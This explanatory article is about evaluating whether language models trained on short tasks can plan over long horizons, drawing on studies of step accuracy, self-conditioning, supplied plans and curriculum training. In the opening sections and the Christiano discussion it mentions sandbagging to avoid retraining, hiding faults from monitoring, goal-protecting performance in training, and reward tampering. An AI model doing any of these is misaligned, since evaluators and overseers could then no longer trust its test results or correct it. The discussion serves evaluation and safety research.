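# Measuring latent long-horizon planning ability in models trained on short tasks

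## What a failed long task does and does not show

Long-horizon tasks, such as running a clinical trial or breaking into a well-defended computer network, require many steps towards a distant result, with later steps depending on earlier ones. Long-horizon planning is the ability to choose and order those steps. Evaluators, who test AI models for developers, governments or research groups, want to know how much of this ability a language model has, because much of the harm that people fear from AI would take days or weeks of connected work. They can seldom tell from the model's training. Long tasks are slow and expensive to train on, so developers have good reason to use shorter ones, and a model trained only on short tasks may or may not manage long ones.

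Suppose a developer trains a model on programming tasks of about ten minutes each. The model reads a specification, writes code and receives a reward if the code passes a set of tests. Nothing carries over to the next task. This is called short-episode training because each attempt, or episode, ends and is scored after a few steps or a short time. An evaluator then gives the model a week-long project, moving a company's billing system to a new database without losing a record. The work looks good for two days, but on the third day the model changes the layout of a table that four finished modules depend on, and it never gets the parts of the system to work together again.

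When a model fails a long task, the evaluator knows only that it did not finish that project with that prompt and those tools. At least four quite different facts about the model could explain the failure.

### Four explanations of one failure

The simplest explanation for a failed long task is that the model lacks the ability to do it, but the missing ability could be planning or execution. Planning is deciding which steps to take and in what order, such as settling the table layout before writing the modules that use it. Execution is carrying out those steps, such as writing the fortieth module as correctly as the first. A model could plan the migration perfectly, ruin it with one careless mistake in execution, and get the same final score as if it had no plan.

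A model may also fail a long task because the test did not draw out an ability it has. Elicitation is any procedure meant to bring out a model's best performance. The easiest kind is prompting, such as telling the model to write a design document first and reread it before every change. Building a scaffold takes more work. A scaffold is the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and a loop in which to act, and one that saves notes to a file may help a model that keeps losing track of its early decisions. Fine-tuning changes the model itself by training the finished model further on chosen examples or rewards, such as records of two hundred successful migrations.

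A model may also fail a long task because it is sandbagging, which means deliberately underperforming on a test. For example, it might break the table layout because the prompt contains signs that a high score will lead its developer to restrict or retrain it.

The last possibility is that the model lacks the ability but would gain it with a little training. It can write modules, trace the dependencies between them and revise a plan when something breaks, but it has never been rewarded for doing all of this together over a week.

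These explanations predict different things when the evaluator goes back and tries harder.

| Explanation | More prompting | A better scaffold | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absent | Little change | Little change, unless the scaffold does the planning | Slow gains at best, even with much data |
| Present, not drawn out | Often a clear gain | Often a clear gain | Quick gain from few examples |
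| Withheld | Little change, unless the prompt removes the reason for holding back | Little change | Quick gain from few good examples, unless the model resists the training |
| Absent, cheap to add | Little change | Little or partial gain | Clear gain after modest training |

Prompts and scaffolds are good at revealing an ability that the first test missed, but much worse at distinguishing between the other three explanations. A scaffold can also supply the ability being tested. If an engineer writes a scaffold that splits the forty-hour billing project into 240 ten-minute tickets in the right order, the model may finish the project without having planned any of it. The result shows that the model and scaffold together can do the job, which may be all that matters for a safety decision, but it is no evidence that the model can plan.

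Fine-tuning gives the evaluator more evidence, but that evidence is still ambiguous. If success jumps afterwards, the model may have been withholding the ability, or the training may have taught it. It helps to ask how much the examples could have taught. Thirty records of honest effort on easy, unrelated tasks contain nothing about databases, so if the model completes the billing project after training on those, it almost certainly had the ability already. If it needed five thousand complete migrations, the training may well have created the ability. There is no sharp line between these cases, or between an ability that is absent and one that is absent but easy to add, since the latter distinction depends only on how much training counts as a little.

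If the success rate does not change, the evaluator has stronger grounds to conclude that the model lacks the ability, but she may have used too few examples or the wrong kind. Both explanations can also be true at once, since a model may lack part of what the project needs while the prompt obscures another part.

Which explanation is right matters because developers use these failures as evidence in safety cases. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough in a stated setting, for example that a company can let customers use a model with open internet access. An inability argument is the part of a safety case in which the developer claims that the system cannot do the harm, whatever it tries. For example, a developer might argue that a model cannot run a week-long intrusion because it fails every week-long project that evaluators give it. Such an argument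 requires the first explanation to be true and the others to be false, along with further premises. Even an ability that the model lacks but could gain with little further training can defeat the argument, if a customer can pay for fine-tuning or a thief can copy the model's weights (the numbers set by training).

Researchers use "latent" in two senses. A latent ability is one that a model has but does not show under the test as given. Several papers on "latent planning", however, mean planning done inside the network without written reasoning, which is more clearly called "unwritten planning". A model that produces a sound migration plan only when told to write one has a latent ability, but it may do no unwritten planning. If a model goes straight to the right table without writing any reasoning, its planning is unwritten, but its ability is not latent because the test shows it.

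### Why short training might leave long planning undeveloped

How an evaluator interprets a failure on the billing project should depend on how often she expects short-episode training to produce long-horizon planning. If it rarely does, she can take the failure more or less at face value, but if it usually does, she should suspect that her test missed the ability.

One reason to expect little planning is that when feedback arrives after ten minutes, some rule simpler than long-term planning will usually earn the same reward. Gradient descent, which adjusts a network's parameters in small steps to improve its score, tends to settle on the simpler rule. In the programming tasks, the rule "make these tests pass" is enough to earn the reward. Nothing in the tasks rewards a model for keeping a table layout stable for code it will write days later.

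The obvious remedy is to train on long tasks, but this has its own difficulties. *AI will change the world, but won't take it over by playing "3-dimensional chess"* (Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman, 2022) describes one that arises in reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward. Suppose a system must choose *H* actions in a row and gets a reward only at the end. If each action has a probability *p* of leading to a dead end, the chance of reaching a meaningful reward is (1 − *p*)^*H*, which shrinks exponentially as *H* grows. With a 5 percent risk per step, about 60 percent of ten-step attempts avoid a dead end, compared with 0.6 percent of hundred-step attempts. Barak and Edelman argue that this was less of a problem for AlphaZero, the system that taught itself chess and Go, because the rules allow few moves and a program can return to an earlier position and try again. A system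 learning to run a company could not undo its dealings with real customers in this way.

By the same formula, though, a model with a 1 percent risk of hitting a dead end at each step still completes about 37 percent of hundred-step attempts. Making a model more reliable on short tasks therefore also makes long training more workable, and the obstacle that looked decisive for the systems of 2022 is weaker for a model that seldom hits a dead end.

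Barak and Edelman conclude that powerful systems will come from training on short-term objectives, even if people later use them for long stretches of work. They also doubt that a system will learn on the job what it lacks. A worker who reads ten pages a day takes in roughly two million tokens (word fragments) a year, while Barak and Edelman expected training runs to use about a trillion. Reading that much at the worker's pace would take about half a million years (the essay gives five million, apparently a slip). They think most of a system's fundamental abilities are fixed by the time training ends.

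Barak and Edelman's best-known example is GPT-3, an OpenAI language model from 2020 that learned to predict the next token of human text. A model could maximise its total score over a long passage of its own making by writing "blah" over and over. The first few would score badly, but after that every "blah" would be easy to predict. GPT-3 did not do this. Barak and Edelman take this as a sign that training on a short-term objective yields a system that pursues that objective and does not trade present score for later score. Their claim is about the model's goals, and it leaves open whether the model could make such a trade if asked to. Most of the essay concerns goals and competitive advantage, and it discusses ability only briefly.

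Evidence from outside machine learning weakly supports the same conclusion. Bayesian Investor's *When Will AIs Develop Long-Term Planning?* (2023) observes that few species seem to plan more than a few days ahead. Beavers build dams and squirrels store food, but these look like specialised instincts that the animals cannot apply to new tasks. Children take years to grasp the idea of next month. This may mean that general planning is hard to acquire, but evolution and childhood differ too much from gradient descent for the inference to be strong.

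The same post has a more useful example, OpenAI's Minecraft-playing system. It learned to make a diamond pickaxe, which takes an expert human about 20 minutes and 24,000 actions. Making the pickaxe requires first collecting eleven other items in sequence, and the developers apparently gave a reward for each of them. The rewards therefore provided much of the plan, and at any stage of training the system only had to discover how to get one new item at the end of a familiar sequence.

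### How long planning might come from short training anyway

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, replied to Barak and Edelman that they had considered only one way for long-term goals to arise, which is that people train for them on purpose. He described two others. In the first, a developer rewards code for how it performs in the hour after release, and the model learns to hide faults from the monitoring. People discover this weeks later and add the incidents to training as examples of what to avoid. The model may then learn not to tamper, or it may learn to avoid only the tampering that people would later catch. Caring about what people find out later is already a longer-term goal. In the second, a model that happens to have a long-term goal performs well in training so that training will leave the goal alone. Edelman thought the second speculative but plausible, and answered that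 it would have to happen very consistently to overturn the essay's conclusion.

This exchange, too, is mainly about goals, but it matters to evaluators in two ways. Corrections of the kind Christiano describes lengthen the time span over which a model receives feedback, so the model may no longer be "trained on short tasks" even though nobody decided to change that. And a model that performs well to protect a goal could also perform badly on a test to protect it. Christiano noted that neither mechanism requires human-level long-range reasoning.

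An earlier discussion under Richard Ngo's *Some thoughts on risks from narrow, non-agentic AI* is the better source on ability itself. Ngo, also an alignment researcher, suggested there that developers would teach systems to reason well on tasks with short feedback loops and then transfer them to real tasks with long ones. Christiano agreed that this was the key point and listed several ways a model might get from horizons of 100 days to 10,000 days.

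The simplest route to long-horizon planning is to repeat a short prediction. A model that can predict tomorrow from today can use that prediction to predict the day after, and so on. A model might also deduce what is good over the longer span, since deduction seems to carry over well from familiar facts to new ones. A third route is abstraction. If a model has learned to group seconds into minutes, minutes into hours and hours into days, the same procedure may group weeks into months, and on a logarithmic scale the jump from 100 days to 10,000 is only a couple more steps. Christiano's remaining route needs hardly any foresight. The model acquires money and other flexible influence today, and tomorrow it follows whatever policy suits the time left.

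He also argued that training on progressively longer tasks selects for ways of reasoning that carry over to longer horizons. If a developer trains on three-second tasks, then thirty-second tasks, then five-minute tasks, each increase weeds out ways of reasoning that only worked at the previous length, and those that remain should be more likely to work at the next one. This is the strongest point in the list, and it gives evaluators a reason to check whether a model was trained on a rising series of lengths. If it was, a failure just beyond the longest training length would be more surprising than the same failure in a model trained at a single length.

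A model that relies on repeating a predictor also repeats its errors, so it should get worse gradually as tasks lengthen. A model that relies on abstraction could fail quite abruptly, at the first level where the pattern from shorter timescales stops holding, for example if weeks do not behave like long days. Christiano claimed only that transfer to longer tasks was plausible. He said there were "pretty wide open empirical questions", including whether a system that predicts well over 1, 10 and 100 minutes will predict well over 1,000, although he thought the optimistic view was fairly common in machine learning. Ngo had not disputed that the ability would transfer, but they disagreed about which goals would transfer with it.

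Developers can also deliberately build a link between short-term rewards and long-term outcomes into training. Christiano mentioned training a model to predict its own judgment one minute later. Redwood Research's *Recursive forecasting* develops a similar proposal for questions that resolve far in the future. Suppose the question is whether a product will still be on sale in a year. In January the model predicts its own February forecast and is rewarded according to how close it came. The February forecast is scored against the March forecast in the same way, and so on, until the last forecast is scored against the actual outcome. Each reward arrives within a month, but together they tie the January forecast to an event in December. The method's weakness is that if every forecast is slightly biased in the same direction, the eleven small biases add up.

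Scoring written plans is another shortcut. A model can write a plan for running a company for a year in an afternoon, and a developer can score it the same day by comparing it with plans written by human experts. *Scheming AIs*, Joe Carlsmith's report on whether AI systems might fake good behaviour during training, discusses the general case, in which people reward short-term behaviour according to whether they think it will lead to the long-term result they want. The report leaves open whether this would produce a model that aims at the result or one that aims at a good assessment. That difference matters less to an argument that a model is unable to plan, because a model that writes excellent year-long plans only to please its assessors still has the ability to write them.

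So it is reasonable to argue that short training leaves long planning undeveloped only if nothing in the training extends past the short episode, which rules out tasks of increasing length, chained forecasts and scored plans. Even then, the argument is a reason to expect undeveloped planning, not proof of it. The billing model in the opening example meets this condition, but it is much harder to say whether any leading commercial model does.

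### How long the training episodes are in 2026

There is very little public information on how long training episodes are. Carlsmith argues that they cannot be extremely long because training takes many repetitions. To train a model directly on yearly profit, a company would have to let it act, wait a year, score it, and repeat this many times, and there isn't enough time. He analyses month-long episodes but doesn't claim that anyone uses them. He also expects models trained on longer episodes to have more practice thinking about distant consequences and to model them better.

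The most specific recent remark comes from Rohin Shah, who heads AGI alignment and safety at Google DeepMind. In an interview that 80,000 Hours published in June 2026, Shah said that developers will not do reinforcement learning on year-long trajectories, but will perhaps do it "over a week or a month at most". This is a guess about what companies will do, and Shah stressed that his opinions were his own, not Google DeepMind's. Rob Wiblin, who conducted the interview, restates the remark in his written summary as a description of the present, "for now, we're running it over a week at most". Those words are not in the transcript, so quoting them as a disclosure of current practice relies on the summary alone.

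OpenAI wrote in July 2026 that the actions of its long-running models may unfold over hours, days or even weeks. This describes how long a model can keep working once started. OpenAI may also train on episodes of more than a week, but the statement doesn't show that it does, because a model may be able to work for longer than any episode it trained on, which is the point in dispute.

These statements leave out most of what an evaluator would want from a developer, including how long the longest episodes last, what share of training they make up, and whether their length rose in stages. They also leave out how far back training credits actions for a later reward, which can differ from the length of an episode. A guest on the podcast AXRP (2025) described a training method called MONA that deliberately separates the two. The model acts over many steps, but training does not credit earlier actions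 for later rewards. This is meant to remove the incentive for multi-step cheating, such as tampering with the reward signal now to collect later. An overseer can still approve a step because it looks wise in the long run, so the method does not obviously leave the model unable to plan. A developer using such a method could truthfully report week-long episodes even though each reward was credited to only a single step.

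An evaluator of a commercial model often cannot tell whether a week-long project is longer than the tasks the model was trained on or well within their range. Researchers who want to know what training on short tasks leaves out have to train models themselves, so that they can control the length of the tasks.

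## Running sums with the plan supplied: separating planning from execution

Before blaming a model's poor planning on short training, an evaluator needs to know that the model failed because of its planning. The final score doesn't show this, but she can test it by giving the model a correct plan and seeing whether it still fails.

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) separates planning from execution with a simple arithmetic task. The researchers gave a model a dictionary of 100 common five-letter words, each paired with a whole number between −99 and 99. On each turn they named a word, and the model had to look up its number, add it to a running total and report the new total. If the words are "alarm" (88), "coach" (−31) and "doubt" (−64), in that order, the correct answers are 88, 57 and −7.

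The sequence of words is the plan. It fixes what the model looks up and in what order, and the model does the same thing with each result, so it has nothing left to decide. The model needs no outside knowledge beyond simple arithmetic, because the dictionary stays in the prompt. The task therefore tests only execution, and the researchers can make it longer without making its steps more complicated.

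Some models had solved short puzzles but failed longer versions of them. Sinha and colleagues pointed out that these models followed the right procedure for many steps before going wrong, which suggests that they had the right plan but made errors in carrying it out. They were responding to other researchers, who had concluded from the same failures that the models could not really reason.

### From step accuracy to horizon length

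Suppose a model gets each step right with probability *p*. Assume that *p* never changes, that the result of one step does not affect the next, and that the model never corrects a mistake, so that a single one ruins the task. The chance of completing *H* steps is then *p*^*H*, which shrinks with length just as in Barak and Edelman's formula for dead ends. Horizon length is the number of steps at which this chance falls to some chosen success rate *s*. Setting *p*^*H* = *s* and taking logarithms of both sides gives *H* ln(*p*) = ln(*s*), so

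*H* = ln(*s*) / ln(*p*).

For a success rate of 50 percent, a step accuracy of 0.99 gives a horizon of about 69 steps, and 0.999 gives about 693. Both models would score almost perfectly on a short test, but the second gets about ten times as far. When *p* is close to 1, the horizon is roughly 0.693 / (1 − *p*), so halving the error rate doubles the horizon.

Testing a model with the plan supplied gives the evaluator a baseline for execution. A model with 99 percent step accuracy finishes a 200-step task only about 13 percent of the time, so failing one doesn't necessarily mean that it cannot plan.

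*Is Your Long-Horizon Benchmark Really Deep?* (2026) reports comparable figures for newer models on long command-line tasks divided into segments. Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed an average of 88 percent of the segments it reached, and GLM-5.3-Flash passed 74 percent. Over six segments, their overall pass rates were 47 percent and 16 percent. These rates match the formula automatically, because each average is a geometric mean, the sixth root of the overall rate. But they do show that a modest difference per segment can produce a threefold difference in the final score.

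The formula assumes constant accuracy, but some steps are harder than others, and a model may get worse as the record of its earlier work grows. It also treats errors as independent, though one mistake may make another more likely. Finally, it rules out self-correction, and people finish long projects largely by noticing mistakes and fixing them. A model that can restore a database from a backup after a bad change might get much further than the formula predicts.

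Models do not reliably correct their own errors, though, and this skill is hard to teach. Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, trained models to recognise and correct artificial errors in chains of reasoning. Performance did not improve significantly, and models often repeated their own errors even after recognising them.

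### Why accuracy falls as the task goes on

Sinha and colleagues first tested seven Qwen3 and Gemma3 models, with 4 billion to 32 billion parameters, without letting them write out any reasoning. All but the two smallest got the first step right almost every time, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50 percent accuracy within 15 turns. By the formula, a model with a 15-step horizon has a constant step accuracy of only about 95.5 percent.

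However, the first step is easier than the rest because the total starts at zero, so the model only has to look up a number and repeat it. Near-perfect accuracy on that step is therefore weaker evidence than it seems. Separate tests support this reading. Models were almost perfect at looking up numbers and at adding pairs of numbers, even over long runs, but they slowly got worse when they had to keep a running total of numbers they were given. They did even worse when they also had to look up the numbers.

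Accuracy also kept falling over successive turns. Sinha and colleagues scored each update on its own, so errors carried forward could not alone explain the decline. If a model wrongly reports 58 instead of 57 and then correctly subtracts 64 to get −6, the second update counts as right.

They considered two explanations for the decline: the model might struggle with a longer record, or it might be imitating its own mistakes. To separate these, they rewrote the model's earlier answers so that a chosen fraction were wrong, then measured its accuracy at turn 100. Even when all the earlier answers were correct, accuracy was lower than at the start, so length does some harm. But accuracy fell further as they inserted more wrong answers, an effect they call self-conditioning. A language model learns to continue text in the most likely way, and after many wrong sums another wrong sum is quite likely.

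Larger models handled length better, but not their own mistakes. Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3, each with hundreds of billions of parameters or more, were almost perfect at turn 100 when the record of earlier answers was correct, but still got worse as the share of wrong answers in it rose. *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* (2026) describes a similar experiment on long written answers, in which errors placed early in the text made later errors more likely and length had a separate harmful effect.

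Self-conditioning cannot explain why Qwen3-32B's horizon is so short. Under the strict measure, a run fails at its first mistake, and until then there are no mistakes to imitate. The effect matters more in tasks that continue after a mistake, such as the billing migration, because a model that has already made several mistakes is less likely to do the next step correctly.

### What written reasoning changes

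The ban on written reasoning severely limited the models. Qwen3-8B even broke the ban by writing sums such as "39 + 51 = 90" in the space for the answer, which Sinha and colleagues counted as errors. When they let the Qwen3 models reason in writing first, self-conditioning disappeared. Accuracy at turn 100 held steady even when every earlier answer in the record was wrong.

They suggest two reasons. These models had gone through reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers over likely continuations, and the experiment deleted their earlier reasoning from the record, so each turn was partly a fresh start. Asking Gemma3 models to think step by step did not remove the effect. The fix also does not seem to be general. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) put failed attempts in the prompts of 11 models on eight reasoning tasks, and performance dropped by 10 to 20 percent.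 Neither outside feedback nor successful self-checking eliminated the problem.

Sinha and colleagues also measured how many additions models could do in a single turn with at least 80 percent accuracy. DeepSeek-V3, answering directly, could not do four, while DeepSeek-R1, the version that reasons in writing, did more than 100. GPT-5 reached 2,176, Claude 4 Sonnet 432, Grok 4 384 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. These results are for 2025 models, and they are hard to compare with the 15-turn figure for Qwen3-32B because the success threshold is higher and the test uses a single turn.

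A network can in theory add a list of numbers in parallel instead of one after another, so Sinha and colleagues repeated the test with chains of 2 × 2 matrix multiplications, which probably do not allow this shortcut in general. No model could multiply even two matrices without written reasoning, but the models did substantially better with it.

An evaluator who allowed only direct answers would have badly underestimated these models. Part of the gap between V3 and R1 comes from R1's extra training rather than elicitation, but prompting alone also produced large gains when it had models reason step by step.

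In a more recent and harder test, *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs* (Pai and Xian, 2026) had the open model gpt-oss-120b compute MD5, a procedure that turns a text into a short code through 64 fixed rounds of arithmetic. The model had instructions for the whole procedure and tools for the arithmetic, but it had to make 196 tool calls in the right order and carry four large numbers from one call to the next. At 99 percent step accuracy, the formula gives a success rate of about 14 percent. Of the 34 runs that produced an answer, 21 got it exactly right. Another 71 runs produced no answer, some of them because Pai and Xian aborted them during development, so the true success rate is somewhere between 20 and 62 percent.

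In the MD5 task, success collapsed when Pai and Xian removed the model's earlier reasoning from its context, although deleting earlier reasoning may have helped in the running-sum task. This is possibly because every running-sum answer states the full current total, while the MD5 model also has to remember which of its four numbers goes where in the next round. An evaluator can't assume that either keeping or deleting earlier reasoning is best for a new task and should probably try both.

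### Supplying the plan as a test

Supplying a correct plan is also a way to diagnose failures on other long tasks. If a model that failed on its own succeeds with the plan, planning was the weak part. If it still fails, the original test has not measured planning.

The answer will often be a matter of degree. A model's success rate is roughly its chance of finding a workable plan times its chance of carrying that plan out. Suppose a model completes the billing migration 10 percent of the time alone and 40 percent of the time with an engineer's plan. Then it finds a workable plan about a quarter of the time, assuming its own workable plans are no harder to carry out than the engineer's. But if it succeeds only 2 percent of the time with the engineer's plan, its score without the plan will be between 0 and 2 percent however well it plans, and that range is too narrow to distinguish good planners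 from bad ones.

A model that succeeds only when given a plan may still be able to plan, since poor elicitation or sandbagging could also explain its own bad plan. An engineer's plan can also give the model information about the task. For example, the model can infer from the step "Export the invoices before you change the tax table" that the invoices depend on the tax table.

The way the evaluator supplies the plan also affects the result. Serval (2026), in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, gave Qwen3-8B a 400-step ledger task in which it had to number each record, add two figures and flag records it had already seen. When he repeated the rules before every record, the model made its first flagging mistake within 25 steps in all eight runs. When he didn't repeat them, first flagging mistakes occurred at a rate of only about 4 per 1,000 steps. Pasting the plan in before every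 step might therefore cause the failure the evaluator is trying to explain.

A short, exact reminder worked much better. In another experiment, Serval changed the model's record count by ten partway through, and the model kept counting from the wrong number in all 20 runs. When he stated the true count before each message, the model recovered within two steps every time.

A model may also ignore the plan. In *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026) had models write a plan and then act with it in the prompt. On ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks, DeepSeek-V4-Flash carried out its planned steps in order in only 27 percent of runs. Having the plan in the prompt raised its success rate from 44 to 48 percent. When software split the task into subgoals and gave them to the model one at a time, success rose to 84 percent.

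Part of that gain may come from better plans, since the software also changed how the model divided up the task. The plans were also the model's own and may have been poor. The check on whether a model followed its plan is not very reliable, because human annotators often disagreed with it and with each other. Still, an evaluator who puts a plan in the prompt and sees no improvement should check whether the model followed it before concluding anything about execution.

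She could instead score the plan alone. *Agent Planning Benchmark* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) does this with 4,209 cases and reports systematic weaknesses in long-horizon planning across 12 models. But it is hard to know what a good plan looks like. Oota and colleagues had a model grade plans for ALFWorld, and the grades hardly correlated with task success (0.18 at most, where 1 is a perfect correlation).

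### Whether the split holds in realistic tasks

A running sum cannot show how a model would handle an open-ended project such as a billing migration. In the sum, the plan is complete before the work starts and there is only one right next step. In a migration, the plan depends on what turns up along the way, several plans might work, and the model can undo some of its mistakes. Sinha and colleagues call improvement on their task "necessary, but not sufficient" for long real-world work. The task requires no planning, so even a perfect score is not evidence of planning ability. A bad score may not matter much if the model can write code in deployment, because a program can add the numbers without error.

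*The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, April 2026) tested GPT-5-mini and Claude 4 Sonnet on more realistic work, collecting more than 3,100 attempts. It lengthened short tasks involving websites, operating systems, databases and a simulated pair of robot arms by inserting necessary steps or joining several tasks together. In all four domains success fell sharply beyond a certain length, but that length was much shorter for websites and robot arms than for databases and operating systems.

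Wang and colleagues conclude that planning errors and memory failures become dominant as tasks get longer. This seems to contradict Sinha and colleagues, but Wang and colleagues define "planning error" very broadly. The category includes bad plans, such as deleting a backup before the data transfer is complete, but also wrong commands and syntax errors made while following a good plan, which count as execution errors here. A language model assigned the labels, and Wang and colleagues compared its labels with a human's on only 40 failed attempts. Agreement was good, but that only shows that the model and the human applied the broad category in the same way. Wang and colleagues never gave the agents a correct plan to see which failures would go away.

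Sinha and colleagues face the reverse problem when they look for self-conditioning in realistic tasks. From another group's annotated failures, they estimate that something similar accounts for roughly 20 percent of failures on GAIA (questions for general assistants), 33 percent on WebShop (online shopping) and 48 percent on ALFWorld. But these estimates include cases where earlier mistakes led the model to make a bad plan. When a model revises its plan as it works, an execution error can lead to a planning error a few steps later, and whoever labels the failure afterwards has to pick one.

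Experiments that change one thing at a time are more informative, and their results differ by task. *LEAD* (2026) covers puzzles that get longer without getting harder at each step. The most effective remedy there was to isolate the steps from one another, which addresses bad execution. *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* (2026) covers questions that a model answers by following links through a network of facts. With the model held fixed, accuracy fell rapidly on longer paths when the model picked whichever link looked best at each step, mainly because of bad early choices, which are a planning failure. So it's risky to apply a diagnosis from one kind of task to another.

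The robot-arm tasks in Wang and colleagues' study come closest to isolating planning. The model had to write out the full list of movements before a simulator carried them out, so it could not lose track of the plan during execution. GPT-5-mini succeeded 93 percent of the time on the shortest tasks, then 41, 26 and 7 percent as they got longer. If each subtask independently succeeded 93 percent of the time, a task would need more than 30 of them for success to fall to 7 percent, and these tasks were much shorter than that. The results vary a lot between runs, and each movement needed exact coordinates, so some failures may be errors of detail in a sound plan. But an accumulation of short-task errors can't easily explain such a steep drop, which suggests that the longer tasks need something that the short ones do not test.

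## Chained maths problems: when training on the long task reveals nothing

A model that still fails a long task after fine-tuning on it does not necessarily lack the ability. In *h1*, Motwani, Ivanova and colleagues (2025) found that training a small model on long chains of maths problems did not improve its score on them, but starting with short chains and working up nearly tripled it. They wanted to improve the model rather than evaluate it, but their comparison of training methods is also a comparison of elicitation methods.

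### How the chains work

The chains come from GSM8K, a collection of school maths problems. Motwani and colleagues replaced a number in each problem with the answer to the one before. A three-link chain might look like this:

1. A baker fills six trays with eight rolls each and keeps 12 rolls for her staff. How many rolls can she sell?
2. A school buys [answer 1] rolls and packs them in bags of four. How many bags does it fill?
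3. A van carries [answer 2] bags per trip and makes five trips a day. How many bags does it carry in three days?

The answers are 36, 9 and 135. The model is given the whole chain at once and writes out its reasoning, but only the final answer counts. If it leaves out the staff's rolls, it gets 48, 12 and 180 and earns no reward, although it handled the second and third problems correctly.

The prompt fixes the order of the problems, so the chains test planning only a little more than running sums do. The model has to work out the steps within each problem, an average of about four dependent operations, but mostly it has to carry results forward without losing them.

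Qwen-2.5-3B Instruct, an open model with about 3 billion parameters, solved 82.79 percent of single problems before any extra training. If its errors were independent, it would solve 68.54 percent (0.8279²) of two-link chains and about 39 percent of five-link chains. It actually solved 35.06 percent of the two-link chains and 3.57 percent of the five-link chains.

Motwani and colleagues account for the shortfall with an extra factor:

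*s*_*j* = *p* · σ_*j* · *s*_(*j*−1)

Here *s*_*j* is the chance that everything is still right after link *j*, and *p* is the accuracy on a single problem. The new factor, σ_*j*, measures how reliably the model does everything else link *j* requires, such as picking out the right earlier answer and putting it in the right place. Both *s*_0 and σ_1 equal 1. If every σ_*j* were 1, this would be the constant-accuracy formula behind horizon length. For two links, 0.3506 = 0.8279 × σ_2 × 0.8279, so σ_2 is about 0.51, and the model solves only about half as many two-link chains as its single-problem accuracy would imply.

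Some of these losses are plainly bookkeeping errors. In one chain, the untrained model correctly worked out that a man had paid $20, and the next problem should have started with 20 gallons of root beer. The model needlessly divided 20 by 4, started with 5 gallons, and ended the chain at −20 instead of 25.

But σ_*j* covers everything that *p* leaves out, so the shortfall could have other causes. Changing a problem's numbers can make it harder, and the model may have seen the original version during training. A second experiment suggests that this might matter. Motwani and colleagues chained problems from MATH, a harder collection, for the larger Qwen-2.5-7B, this time rewriting numbers in terms of earlier answers without changing their values. The model solved 74 percent of single problems. If its errors were independent, it would solve about 55 percent of chains of two, and it solved 52.6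 percent. For chains of three there was a real gap again, with 29.4 percent solved compared with about 41 percent predicted. Since the model and the problems changed too, it's hard to say how much of the original shortfall came from the new numbers.

### Four ways to train

Motwani and colleagues then trained the 3-billion-parameter model by reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for anything else. They compared four choices of chain length: single problems only, five-link chains only, a uniform mix of lengths one to five, and a curriculum of 200 training steps on single problems, then 200 on two-link chains, and so on up to five links. All four used the same amount of compute. The table gives accuracy in percent.

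| Training | Single problems | Two links | Three links | Five links |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.79 | 35.06 | 20.07 | 3.57 |
| Single problems only | 86.80 | 37.14 | 21.43 | 3.87 |
| Five-link chains only | 82.71 | 43.36 | 20.41 | 1.49 |
| Uniform mix | 82.80 | 12.66 | 2.04 | 0.00 |
| Curriculum | 85.97 | 58.51 | 36.39 | 9.82 |

Training on single problems improved the model on those problems and changed little else. The first stage of the curriculum, a shorter run of the same kind, did slightly better on two-link chains, at 39.42 percent, but this was far below the 58.51 percent at the end of the curriculum.

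Other experiments also find that practising skills separately is not enough. In *OMEGA* (2025), models that became good at two mathematical skills through reinforcement learning still usually failed problems that needed both. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) reports the same for operations on data structures such as search trees. Training on two-link problems does seem to help with three-link ones. In *Composition-RL* (2026), adding two-link problems to the training raised accuracy on three-link problems from 40 to 69 percent for a model with 4 billion parameters and from 58 to 78 percent for one with 30 billion, so the effect isn't confined to very small models.

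Horizon-matched training means fine-tuning on tasks as long as those in the test, which here meant training only on five-link chains. Accuracy at five links fell from 3.57 to 1.49 percent. These percentages fit a test of 336 chains, so the drop would be from 12 solved chains to 5, which could be chance. The curriculum's 9.82 percent would be 33 solved chains, which is hard to attribute to chance.

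Training on a uniform mix of chain lengths left the model much worse at two-link chains than it was before training, which is strange because Motwani and colleagues kept the best version from each run. Their theory predicts only that mixing lengths should take about five times as long as the curriculum. Something may have gone wrong in that run, so it is weak evidence against mixing lengths.

Almost all of the curriculum's gain on five-link chains came before the model had trained on any. It scored 9.23 percent on them after the four-link stage, and the last 200 steps added about two more solved chains. An evaluator who wants to know what a model can do at a given length may therefore learn more by training it on slightly shorter problems than on problems of that length.

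### Why long chains gave the model so little to learn from

This happens because the training algorithm learns from differences in reward between attempts at the same chain. The model makes 16 attempts at each chain. The algorithm compares each attempt's reward with the group's average, then makes better-than-average attempts more likely and worse ones less likely. If all 16 fail, every reward is 0 and equals the average, so the model learns nothing from that chain. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that the problems a model most needs to learn from therefore give it no signal.

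At two links, where the success rate is 35 percent, all 16 attempts fail in only about one group in a thousand. At five links, where it is 3.57 percent, all 16 fail in about 56 percent of groups, and probably more in practice, because some chains are much harder than others. So the five-link chains still gave some training signal, though it was sparse. For a project like the billing migration, where an untrained model might succeed once in a thousand tries, more than 98 percent of groups would be useless.

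In Motwani and colleagues' model, the signal-to-noise ratio of a training update is proportional to the number of attempts times the success rate. The success rate shrinks exponentially with length, as in Barak and Edelman's argument about dead ends, so the number of attempts per update has to grow exponentially to compensate.

A curriculum avoids this because the model moves to a new length only once it is reliable at the previous one, so success is never very rare. The attempts needed per update then grow only in proportion to the length. This result rests on simplifying assumptions, such as the model not forgetting earlier stages. The abstract of *h1* originally stated that a curriculum "achieves" the exponential improvement, but the version listed for ICML 2026 has the more cautious "could achieve".

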